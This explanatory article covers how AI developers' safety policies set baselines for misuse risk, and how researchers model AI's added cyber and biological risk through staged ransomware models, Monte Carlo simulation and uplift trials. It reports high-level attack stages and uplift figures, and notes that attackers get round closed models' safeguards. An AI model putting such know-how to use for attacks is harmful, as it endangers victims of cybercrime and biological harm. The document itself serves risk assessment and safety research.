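Only Microsoft's baseline clearly changes as AI improves. Amazon's does too if "existing tools" include chatbots. The two-year gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's baselines matters more than its length might suggest, because ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and GPT-4 in early 2023. A new model would probably show more uplift over the tools of 2021 than over the best models of 2023.

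Most of these baselines cover only part of a policy. Anthropic gives 2023 as an example in a footnote, and its threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons has no dated baseline. OpenAI's lowest tier for such weapons instead uses public information and search engines as the baseline.

Cyberattacks are less well covered. Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and found that only Google DeepMind's specified a counterfactual. Anthropic had dropped its cyber category in February 2026. OpenAI's thresholds describe abilities, such as automating an entire attack on a reasonably well defended target. Its May 2026 policy still has no dated baseline for them. A developer can test for such an ability without choosing a baseline, but the result doesn't show how much risk the model adds.

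Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses both kinds of baseline. A model reaches a misuse threshold if it adds enough expected harm compared with a world without generative AI. When the company decides whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable, it also considers what other public models can do and how well protected they are. For the model that helps a crew break into small companies, the first step would use the gain of 22 points, and the second could also consider the gain of only 2 points over a competitor's model. The fixed baseline ensures that the company notices the danger, but the second step can still allow drift.

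Meta has changed its standard since 2025. Its first policy reserved the most serious rating for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. Two equally capable models could therefore both avoid the rating, because attackers could use either. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced that policy in April 2026, the main test is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to the outcome, defined as being a material factor in it. The older test still applies in one part of the most serious rating. For models rated high risk, the revision also replaced "do not release" with the less strict "deploy with mitigations".

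Meta's new policy still uses two different baselines. It covers only outcomes that are "net new", meaning that nobody could currently bring them about as described without general-purpose AI. But its definition of an uplift study lets the group without the new model use "existing AI models". If that group used the best open model in the break-in example, the study would measure an uplift of 7 points, although the new model adds 22 points compared with a world without generative AI.

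## How is a model of added risk built?

Once an analyst has chosen a baseline, the remaining work is to estimate the expected harm in both worlds. In December 2025 SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published one of the first systematic attempts to do this for cyberattacks, with co-authors from Cisco, RAND and several universities. The study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, follows six steps:

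1. Choose a set of attack scenarios.
2. Split the risk in each scenario into four numbers.
3. Estimate those numbers for a world without useful AI.
4. Choose key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities, such as benchmark scores, that show how capable an AI model is.
5. Ask experts how the four numbers would change if attackers had AI with a given score.
6. Combine the estimates, including their uncertainty, into one figure per scenario.

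### Scenarios and their four numbers

The researchers defined each scenario by who attacks, what they attack and how. They dropped unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists sabotaging a power grid, and ended up with nine scenarios. These range from an amateur redirecting a company's invoices by phishing, through ransomware gangs, to a leading state's spies stealing missile designs.

They also dropped any scenario in which they expected AI to make a negligible difference. That is sensible for a study of where AI is dangerous, but it means the nine scenarios can't show what share of cybercrime AI makes worse.

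The four numbers are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Here is an invented example:

baseline: 100 attackers × 20 attempts × 5% × $200,000 = $20 million a year

with AI: 120 attackers × 25 attempts × 6% × $200,000 = $36 million a year

AI adds $16 million a year to the risk, multiplying it by 1.8. Three changes of 20% to 25% produce this increase because their effects multiply.

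It's harder to say how much of the $16 million comes from each change, because the answer depends on the order in which we make them. If the number of attackers rises first, it adds $4 million (from $20 million to $24 million). If it rises last, it adds $6 million (from $30 million to $36 million). Logarithms remove the problem, since they turn multiplication into addition:

ln 1.2 + ln 1.25 + ln 1.2 = ln 1.8

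0.182 + 0.223 + 0.182 ≈ 0.588

Extra attackers account for about 31% of the rise, extra attempts for 38% and the better chance of success for 31%, calculated by dividing each term by the total.

SaferAI's researchers divided the increases in their own scenarios this way. They describe the result as a Shapley value, the average of what a cause adds across every order in which the causes could arrive. On a logarithmic scale, a factor adds the same amount in every order, so its Shapley value is its logarithm. In the example, averaging the dollar increases over every order gives almost the same shares.

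These shares don't measure how much harm each remedy would prevent. If the police forced attackers back to 20 attempts a year and nothing else changed, the harm would fall from $36 million to $28.8 million. That would remove 45% of the added risk, although the extra attempts account for only 38% of it.

Most attacks have several stages, so the chance of success has to be broken down by stage. The researchers took the stages from the ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' techniques and kept only those where a failure would make the whole attack fail. They estimated the chance of passing each stage given success at the earlier ones, then multiplied these chances together. Where either of two methods would get the attacker through a stage, they used the chance that at least one works. If one method has a 30% chance and the other 40%, that chance is 1 − (0.7 × 0.6) = 58%.

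Because the model multiplies the chances of passing each stage, there is a limit to how much AI help with any one stage can raise the overall chance of success. If attackers already pass a stage 80% of the time, even perfect help with it can raise their overall chance by a factor of at most 1.25.

### A baseline for one kind of ransomware

The study gives its full workings for one scenario. A gang of about ten people breaks into a company with $10 million to $50 million in revenue through a flaw in internet-facing software. The gang copies the company's files, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom.

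Nobody keeps a register of such gangs, so the researchers started with a larger group and narrowed it down:

- They assumed 700 "affiliates", criminals who use ransomware supplied by someone else in return for a share of the takings.
- They took about 200 of these to be gangs of roughly ten people.
- They assumed that 80 of the gangs attack companies of this size.
- Of those, they estimated that 32 both steal and encrypt files.
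- About 10 of the 32 would get in by exploiting a software flaw.

They put the number of attempts at 200 per gang per year and the chance of success at 6.4%. For the damage, they estimated $650,000 in recovery costs and an average ransom of $165,000, on the assumption that 30% of victims pay about $550,000 each. Rounding the damage to $0.8 million gives the baseline:

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

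As a check, the researchers scaled up the ransom payments to cover all 700 affiliates and got about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, counted $813 million in ransoms worldwide for 2024. The totals are reasonably close, but that doesn't confirm the individual numbers, because half as many gangs making twice as many attempts would give the same total.

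Some of those numbers are very uncertain. The researchers' sources put the share of ransomware attacks that involve stolen data at 30% to 96%. They used 40% for gangs that both steal and encrypt. Using 93%, a figure from another of their sources, would have more than doubled the number of gangs and therefore the baseline. The chance of success is also hard to check, because calculating it requires a count of failed attacks, and neither gangs nor their intended victims publish many of those.

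Costs also change quickly for reasons that may have nothing to do with AI. In the survey behind the $650,000 figure, the average cost of recovering from ransomware, for companies of all sizes, fell by almost half between 2024 and 2025. An analyst who used 2024 as the baseline for 2025 could attribute that drop to AI.

Another difficulty is that recent data may already reflect criminals' use of AI. SaferAI's baseline is supposed to describe a world in which attackers' AI couldn't solve even the easiest benchmark task in the study. The researchers argue that most of their data predate widespread use of AI by criminals, noting that in May 2024 GPT-4o, then a leading model, solved only 12.5% of the tasks in one of their two benchmarks. But even that is more than the baseline allows, and their figure for recovery cost comes from a 2025 survey. Older data would contain less of AI's effect, but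 would also describe older gangs and defences.

A baseline that includes some of AI's effect can make the estimate of added risk too low. But if the analyst calculates added risk by multiplying the baseline by an assumed percentage increase, the estimate will be too high.

An error in the baseline matters less if the analyst reports a ratio instead of a dollar amount. Suppose the invented example should have had 200 attackers without AI and 240 with it. AI would still multiply the risk by 1.8, but it would add $32 million instead of $16 million. SaferAI gives its main results as ratios, which is probably wise. But a ratio can't express the risk AI adds through a kind of attack that doesn't happen yet, because any multiple of a zero baseline is zero.

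### From benchmark scores to attackers

To estimate the risk with AI, the researchers needed a measure of how capable the attackers' AI is. They considered 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. They wanted tests that other researchers trusted, that models hadn't already mastered, and whose tasks could be ranked by difficulty. They rejected most of the others because those relied on multiple-choice questions or on an AI model to mark the answers.

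They then linked each parameter to one of the two benchmarks. BountyBench, for instance, helped them estimate how many gangs there are and how often those gangs break in. Some links are weak. They linked ransom size to Cybench because some of its puzzles involve encryption, but they concede that ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark. Neither benchmark measures how well a model deceives people, though several scenarios depend on phishing.

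The study summarises an AI model's ability by the hardest task it can solve, and assumes that it can solve every easier one. Real models can fail easier tasks and still solve harder ones. In the BountyBench results that the researchers used, OpenAI's best coding agent had solved five of 47 tasks, which they ranked as the 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st easiest. Those ranks add up to 113. The researchers treated the agent as able to solve only the 14 easiest tasks, because the ranks of those tasks add up to 105 and adding the 15th would exceed 113. This estimate includes 12 tasks the agent hadn't solved and leaves out three harder ones that it had.

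Someone has to judge what a benchmark score means for attackers, because benchmarks don't measure crime. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the ransomware scenario, the experts considered a series of increasingly difficult tasks. For each task, they assumed that attackers had an AI model that could do it, then estimated quantities such as the number of gangs and how often each stage of an attack would succeed. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between those two limits. The experts then discussed their reasons at an online workshop and gave new estimates.

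Ten parameters at five levels of difficulty required 50 estimates from each expert for a single scenario. The researchers considered this too slow and expensive to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so they prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different kinds of security specialist. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values. The researchers tried both methods on the ransomware scenario, and the simulated experts predicted a much smaller increase in risk than the human experts did.

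Estimating each part separately lets readers see where experts disagree, which the researchers give as a reason for publishing numbers they regard as very uncertain. An analyst could instead ask experts directly how much damage a scenario would cause with and without AI. That would be quicker, and the experts might account for things the model leaves out, but if two of them disagreed, nobody could tell whether they differed over the number of gangs or the chance of a break-in.

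### Combining uncertain estimates

By this stage each parameter has a range of possible values, and the analyst needs a range for their product. Multiplying all the lowest values and then all the highest would give a range that is far too wide, because the parameters are unlikely to all be at their lowest, or all at their highest, at once.

Monte Carlo simulation is a way round this. A computer draws a random value for each parameter, choosing likely values more often than unlikely ones, and multiplies them. It records the answer and starts again. Three draws for the invented example with AI might look like this:

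| Draw | Attackers | Attempts each | Chance of success | Damage | Yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 22 | 5.5% | $180,000 | $24.0 million |
| 2 | 150 | 30 | 7% | $250,000 | $78.8 million |
| 3 | 105 | 24 | 5% | $150,000 | $18.9 million |

SaferAI's simulations use 100,000 draws. The average of the draws is the expected harm, and the share of draws above, say, $50 million is the estimated chance that the harm exceeds that amount.

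The average is often higher than the product of the best guesses. In the table it is about $41 million, compared with $36 million from the best guesses, because one very bad draw outweighs two mild ones. The effect is larger in the ransomware scenario, where the ranges extend much further above the best guesses than below them. The researchers' best guess was 10 gangs, but they allowed for as few as 1 or as many as 40.

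For quantities such as these, they used a distribution whose average is:

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6

If we treat 1 and 40 as the absolute limits, the average is 13.5 gangs. Doing the same for attempts and damage, and keeping the chance of success at 6.4%, raises the baseline from $102 million to about $182 million a year. An analyst who simulated the harm with AI and compared it to a baseline made from best guesses would therefore find added risk even if AI had changed nothing.

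The simulation also has to use the same value in both worlds for any uncertain quantity that AI doesn't change. Suppose that in the invented example the damage per attack is the same with and without AI, but could be anything from $100,000 to $300,000. If a draw uses $100,000 for both worlds, AI adds $8 million of harm, and if it uses $300,000 for both, AI adds $24 million. But if the simulation draws the damage separately for each world, it may use $300,000 without AI and $100,000 with AI. The harm would then be $30 million without AI and $18 million with AI, and AI would appear to have prevented $12 million of damage.

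An expert who is pessimistic about one parameter may be pessimistic about the others too. SaferAI's researchers therefore took all the values in each draw from the same expert, which preserves such patterns.

### What the nine models found

Attackers with the best AI of late 2025 caused more expected harm than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative increase was in phishing by amateurs, where the simulated experts thought AI would help attackers research victims and write personalised emails. The factor that contributed most to the increase varied between scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker.

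The two exceptions were ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the decrease probably came from how they expressed uncertainty. Their ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same. The two decreases are therefore poor evidence that AI makes these attacks less dangerous.

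The study's second level of AI was a hypothetical model that could do all the benchmark tasks, and the estimated risks were again significantly higher. For sabotage of a large electricity company, the simulated experts thought that 2025 AI couldn't help much with sophisticated break-ins but that a model at the second level probably could. By July 2026 the best models had solved about 93% of Cybench, according to Anterola and colleagues, so for some parameters the second level may now be closer to reality.

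For ransomware against smaller companies, the simulated experts' estimates changed as follows. The table gives most likely values, with 90% ranges in brackets where the sources provide them:

| Parameter | Baseline | With the best AI of late 2025 | With AI that can do all the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Chance of getting in | 60% | 66% (18–93%) | 77% (25–92%) |
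| Chance of running malicious code | 50% | 61% (10–92%) | 60% (23–90%) |
| Chance of gaining an administrator's powers | 70% | 76% (18–95%) | 82% (26–95%) |
| Chance of spreading through the network | 65% (50–80%) | 70% (45–86%) | 71% (46–89%) |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 ($0.3–1.5 million) | $703,000 ($0.3–1.8 million) | $761,000 ($0.4–1.5 million) |

Multiplying the changes in the most likely values, including small changes in the ransom and the final encryption stage, suggests that the AI of late 2025 roughly doubled the risk in this scenario. This estimate is rough because most likely values are not averages, and it excludes any change in the number of attempts. The human experts expected a much larger increase.

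The ranges of the estimates are also far wider than the changes attributed to AI. The simulated experts put the most likely chance of getting in at 66% with AI, up from 60% without it, but their range runs from 18% to 93%, so they were very unsure how often such gangs succeed at all.

Several assumptions tend to make the estimate of added risk too high. The study assumes that every attacker in a scenario makes full use of AI and has complete access to its dangerous abilities, by getting round a closed model's safeguards or by using a modified open model. If only half the attackers in the invented example had this access and made full use of it, and the rest gained nothing, AI would add about $8 million instead of $16 million. The study also holds defences constant, so it leaves out whatever defenders gain from AI.

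Other assumptions could make the estimate of added risk too low. The study counts only economic damage, and it doesn't model entirely new kinds of attack. Asking for averages may also miss rare disasters that account for much of the expected harm. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but think the models can already help show which risks deserve attention first.

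### From $500 billion to a figure for one model

SaferAI's scenarios don't add up to a total for all cybercrime. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues started instead with an estimate of what all cybercrime costs. They wanted to express the differently worded thresholds in developers' safety policies as expected harm, so that outsiders could compare them.

They started with an early 2026 estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, which put the worldwide cost at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate draws on surveys of British businesses and American individuals, and on worldwide security spending. Losses reported to the FBI for 2024 were $16.6 billion, about one-thirtieth as much.

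The FBI's figure covers losses that people reported to a single American agency, whereas the larger figure covers the whole world and includes unreported crime and money spent on defence. Anterola and colleagues treat the FBI's figure as a lower bound. Any estimate of added risk that is a percentage of the baseline depends heavily on which figure is used. If AI made cybercrime 5% more costly, it would add $25 billion a year to the larger figure and $0.83 billion to the smaller one. Even within the larger figure's 90% interval, the added cost could be anywhere from $5 billion to $50 billion.

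For each type of attack, the paper defines the added harm by the same subtraction as in the $20 million example.

The authors divided the $500 billion among ten types of attack and assumed how a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would change each one. For stealing passwords by phishing, they assumed a baseline of 80 million attempts a year, a 10% chance of success and $10,000 of damage, or $80 billion in all. They then assumed that AI would lead to 20% more attempts and that 12% of these extra attempts would succeed:

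16 million extra attempts × 12% × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

This calculation is narrower than the paper's definition because it leaves the original 80 million attempts at their old success rate. If AI also raised their success rate to 12%, the added harm from phishing would be $35.2 billion. The paper's total for all ten types, $67.9 billion a year, therefore includes harm from the new attempts AI brings but not from any improvement in the existing ones.

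About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from common, mostly low-skill crimes such as phishing and invoice fraud. The paper warns against treating this as a finding, because its numbers for the ten types were chosen to add up to $500 billion.

The estimate for attacks on the networks of large companies assumes a 60% chance of success, because Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network, a 32-step task, in 6 of 10 attempts. Multiplying the chances of success at each stage, borrowed from SaferAI's ransomware scenario, gives only 8.4%. The paper describes this sevenfold gap as an open question. Using the lower figure would cut the contribution of these attacks from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

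SaferAI assumed that attackers have complete access to the AI. Anterola and colleagues instead multiply the added harm by a number that depends on how the developer releases the model:

| How the developer releases the model | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access through the developer's servers | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| The same, with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | $39.3 billion |
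| Access for vetted customers only | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Use inside the company only | Close to 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

Where the table gives a range, the multiplier varies with the attacker. Vetting, for example, excludes amateurs much more effectively than states, because an amateur would rarely pass an identity check, but a state's agents could pose as a legitimate company.

With these multipliers, a developer can compare open release with controlled access, as Kapoor and colleagues recommended in 2024. On these figures, publishing the weights would add another $67.9 billion a year to the harm from public access, but that result follows entirely from the assumption that publication doubles the harm. The multipliers are all priors, meaning unmeasured starting assumptions that better evidence should replace.

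The authors compare the results with $1 billion, the damage from a single incident that California's SB 53 treats as catastrophic. To bring the added harm below that level, safeguards would have to cut criminals' effective access to 1.5% of what they would have with public access (1 ÷ 67.9). A yearly total isn't really comparable with a limit for one incident, since thousands of small thefts could exceed $1 billion without any catastrophe. The authors acknowledge this and use the figure only as a rough reference.

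Their most robust result is that public access exceeds it. This holds even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year, since the added harm would still be $13.6 billion. But that calculation changes only the baseline and keeps every other assumption. It also uses a baseline without AI, so the $13.6 billion isn't the harm that a developer would prevent by withholding this one model.

### When there are no past attacks to count

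Anterola and colleagues tried to apply the same method to biological weapons, with casualties in place of dollars, and decided that the evidence was too thin to support a numerical estimate. Analysts of cybercrime have at least some data on attempts, successes and damage. Sophisticated biological attacks have almost never been attempted in modern times, so nobody has observed how often they succeed, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can still give estimates, but there are too few past attacks to test them against.

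*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* points out that the absence of attacks limits how high the baseline can be. The limit is loose, though. If some kind of attack had a 2% chance of happening each year, there would still be a 36% chance of seeing none in 50 years. If the yearly chance were 0.1%, the chance of seeing none would be 95%. Fifty years without an attack therefore favour the lower figure but don't rule out the higher one, which is 20 times as large.

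The available tests of AI also cover the wrong parts of the problem. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from the first idea to evading detection. Most tests measure whether a model can supply knowledge, which matters mainly in the early stages. Most attempts would probably fail in the later stages, which depend more on materials, equipment and practical skill. Anterola and colleagues found no test that covers all six stages, that several companies have validated and that models haven't already mastered.

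If attackers already have an 80% chance of passing a stage, perfect help with it raises their overall chance of success by only a quarter. For the same reason, a model that supplies knowledge perfectly may add little risk if that knowledge is already easy to obtain. The authors consider this reassurance temporary, because AI tools for designing proteins and automating laboratories are beginning to help with practical work too. Multiplying the probabilities of the stages can understate the risk if attackers have several ways to pass one of them.

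The paper therefore describes the evidence that a threshold would need. Experts would estimate AI's effect on each of the practical stages, and a Monte Carlo simulation would combine their estimates. Nobody has yet published a set of these estimates that several companies have validated.

Another approach is to skip the stages and estimate how a specific advance in AI would change the yearly chance of a catastrophe. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes 2025 work of this kind by Righetti and Halstead. They supposed, for example, that AI caused a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza. They then estimated how much this would raise the chance that a lone terrorist causes an epidemic.

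Suppose, with invented figures, that experts put the yearly chance of such an epidemic at 0.2% without the advance and 0.5% with it. The advance adds 0.3 percentage points. If the epidemic would kill a million people, the added risk amounts to 3,000 additional expected deaths a year, even though the epidemic would remain very unlikely in any given year.

An expert asked about the risk "if AI reaches this level" may picture a later year that also has cheaper laboratory equipment and better vaccines, so the question has to exclude changes that AI didn't cause.

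How an analyst combines the experts' answers can matter just as much. Suppose three experts put the yearly chance at 0.1%, 0.2% and 1% without the advance, and at 0.15%, 0.6% and 1.1% with it. The median estimate rises from 0.2% to 0.6%, an increase of 0.4 points. But the increases the experts themselves expect are 0.05, 0.4 and 0.1 points, with a median of 0.1. An analyst who reports only the median estimates with and without the advance would make the added risk look four times as large as the typical expert believes it is.

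## What do experiments with and without AI show?

SaferAI's experts had to estimate how much AI helps attackers, because benchmark scores don't measure it. An uplift trial measures this help directly, one task at a time, by comparing volunteers who have an AI model with others who have only ordinary tools. Researchers assign volunteers to the two groups at random. If volunteers could choose, the most skilled might all pick AI, and the researchers couldn't separate their skill from the model's help.

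### What a good trial needs

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) explain how to design such a trial in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. The control group should have search engines, documentation and whatever else people normally use, since taking these away would make the AI look more useful than it is. They also want the AI to attempt the task alone. If it does as well as the people using it, they may only have been passing on its answers.

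The right participants depend on the threat model. Students can stand in for amateurs, but a trial with them shows little about a state's weapons programme. Nobody can recruit a random sample of would-be terrorists, and *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concedes that a truly representative group is probably impossible. It recommends recording participants' backgrounds to learn how different people work with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues add that researchers should decide in advance how much training participants get and what extra tools the model has, because both could increase the uplift.

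Volunteers can't build a real weapon, so they do a safer task that needs similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking whether uplift on one such task predicts uplift on others like it. Nobody can safely check whether uplift on these tasks predicts uplift on building a real weapon.

They measure uplift as a ratio:

uplift ratio = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

A ratio of 1 means AI made no difference. The ratio is convenient for comparing tasks, but it doesn't show how common success is. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 10% to 50% both give a ratio of 5, but the first adds 4 percentage points and the second adds 40. With the same number of attempts and the same damage per success, the larger rise adds ten times as much expected harm.

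If nobody in the control group succeeds but someone with AI does, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a sign that AI has given people a new ability. In a small trial, an infinite ratio can also arise by chance. If 10% of people could do the task without AI, a control group of ten would still have no successes about 35% of the time.

A trial also needs enough people. Vaccaro and colleagues want a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold rise in the success rate. If 10% of people succeed without AI, a trial needs about 30 people in each group to have that chance of detecting a rise to 50%, and about 330 to detect a rise to 20%. Yet doubling attackers' success rate would double the expected harm. Trials that use graded scores can need fewer people than those with a pass-or-fail result, but none of the biology and cyber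 trials below had more than 77 people in a group.

A small trial that finds no statistically significant difference doesn't show that AI has no effect. Before anyone calls a model safe on such evidence, Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to test whether the data rule out an effect large enough to worry about.

### Biology on paper

Two studies from early 2024 found no significant gain over the internet alone. The research institute RAND had 15 teams plan biological attacks, and graders scored how viable the plans were. OpenAI gave 100 people, in four groups of 25, research tasks connected with creating a biological threat. Anthropic then ran its own trials in 2025, in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Vaccaro and colleagues collected the ratios:

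| Trial | AI tested | Uplift ratio | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, early 2024 | Models of 2023 | 0.94 | No |
| OpenAI, early 2024 | GPT-4 | 1.15 | No |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.1 | Yes |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | No |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7 | No |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 2.5 | Yes |

The ratios rise with newer models, and Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presents its results as an update to the earlier finding of no difference. But the tasks, participants and graders also changed between 2024 and 2025, along with the models.

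The review gives no intervals for these ratios, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results give some idea of how uncertain they are. Its ratio was 2.1 in one trial and 1.5 in the next, on the same kind of task. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of AI developers' safety practices, describes groups of 8 to 10 people who had up to two days to write a plan. In groups this small, one or two strong plans can change the average a lot.

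The outcome measure is also a problem because a plan with 2.5 times as many marks isn't 2.5 times as likely to work. An analyst therefore can't use this ratio in a risk model as the change in the chance of success.

Anthropic's later trials show the problem more clearly. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's report on the tests of a new model), Anthropic describes a trial in which biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, each of which would be enough to make the whole procedure fail. The results were:

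| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Anthropic reports that the biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than six others who had only the internet. Yet even the best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, and every protocol from either group would fail if followed exactly. A protocol with fewer mistakes is probably still more useful to someone who has time to find and correct them, but the trial doesn't measure how much more.

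The newer Opus 4.6 also did worse than Opus 4.5. This may be partly because its users had three days to fit in their 16 hours of work, while Opus 4.5 users had four. Chance could easily explain the rest of the difference.

By June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, some of the company's human tests no longer compared people with and without AI. In a biology trial, five teams of three worked with the model and reported moderate to high uplift over what they imagined they would have done without it. Every team's plan had at least one critical gap. A chemistry trial did include a control group. Seven chemists had the model, three had only the internet, and Anthropic reports significant uplift. With three people in the control group, one unusually weak or strong chemist could change the result considerably.

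Another of the June exercises asked six teams to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. Two of the three teams with a general biologist did better than all three teams with a plant specialist, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours. But no team worked without AI, so the exercise didn't measure the time saved or test whether the specialists would have done better than the general biologists without the model.

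### Biology at the computer and in the laboratory

Two larger studies, both published in February 2026, tested novices with AI models from 2025 and got quite different results.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices hard problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with several AI models and working with only the internet. Another 47, who could program, each typically did one longer task under one of these conditions. People with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

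That figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose by a smaller factor, roughly 3.4 times, from about 5% to just over 17%. In odds, 5% is 1 to 19 and 17% is about 1 to 5, so the odds ratio is larger. On a test of practical virology questions, novices with AI scored 28%, compared with 5% for novices without it and 22% for human experts.

The exception was a long virology problem on which people scored 53% with AI and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues had given all the participants the scientific paper behind the problem, and think this removed most of the need for AI. They had also left out part of the instructions by mistake, which makes this result less reliable than the others. If they are right about the paper, much of AI's help on such tasks is in finding the right source, and people who already have that source gain little from AI.

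The other study took place in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 people with little laboratory experience attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants worked for eight weeks without a teacher. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests.

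The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter, making no difference, or more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They estimate that, because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is some evidence against a very large effect, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

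Their other measures suggest that AI helped. Among people with AI, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, the completion rate was higher among people with AI. The researchers also combined the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less trust than the main measure.

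Differences between the AI models are unlikely to explain the gap between the two studies, because the models were of about the same generation. The laboratory work required manual skill, and both groups there rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models also often gave wrong answers about which genetic sequences and materials to use, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Anthropic had found no uplift in a 2024 laboratory pilot, but it tested only eight people on basic tasks, which nearly everyone did surprisingly well.

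So in a risk model that divides an attack into stages, a large gain on written questions shouldn't be applied to the practical stages. The laboratory trial may have been easier than a real attempt in some ways, since Hong and colleagues supplied the building, equipment and materials and let people do the tasks separately.

### Cyberattacks

Trials of security work can be much more realistic, because people can attack a practice network without hurting anyone. In an early experiment by Meta, 62 of its staff attempted a hacking challenge with and without AI, and there was no significant difference in the results, according to Vaccaro and colleagues' review. More recent trials have found large gains from using AI.

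*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) studied reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Attackers do this to find flaws, and defenders do it to understand malicious software. In the experiment, 24 novices and 24 experts each analysed two programs, using AI for only one of them, chosen at random. AI raised novices' rate of understanding by about 98%, to the experts' level, but helped the experts very little. The AI sometimes reported security flaws that did not exist, which wasted some experts' time.

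An average over all 48 people would have hidden this difference. In a risk model, the same AI might make amateurs much more successful but barely change the success of professional gangs.

The most realistic trial so far is probably *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026). It recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing, which means breaking into a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. It paired people with similar experience and gave one person in each pair a coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, running on a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network. Experts then scored the weaknesses each person had demonstrated, from 1 point for minor information to 8 for complete control of a machine.

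| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
| Average number of weaknesses found | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| People who reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The person with AI had the higher score in 18 of the 20 pairs, which would be very unlikely if AI made no difference (p < 0.001). The last row is the most useful for estimating risk because it approximates the chance of success. AI raised that figure by 50 percentage points, from 15% to 65%. A rough 95% interval for the increase, calculated from these counts without allowing for the pairing, is 24 to 76 points, and even 24 points would be a large uplift.

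AI seems to have helped mainly with getting into the internal network. People who got in found weaknesses on about eight machines each, with or without AI. This comparison is somewhat biased against AI, since the three people who got in without it were probably among the most skilled. One person without AI also had the highest score, 158.

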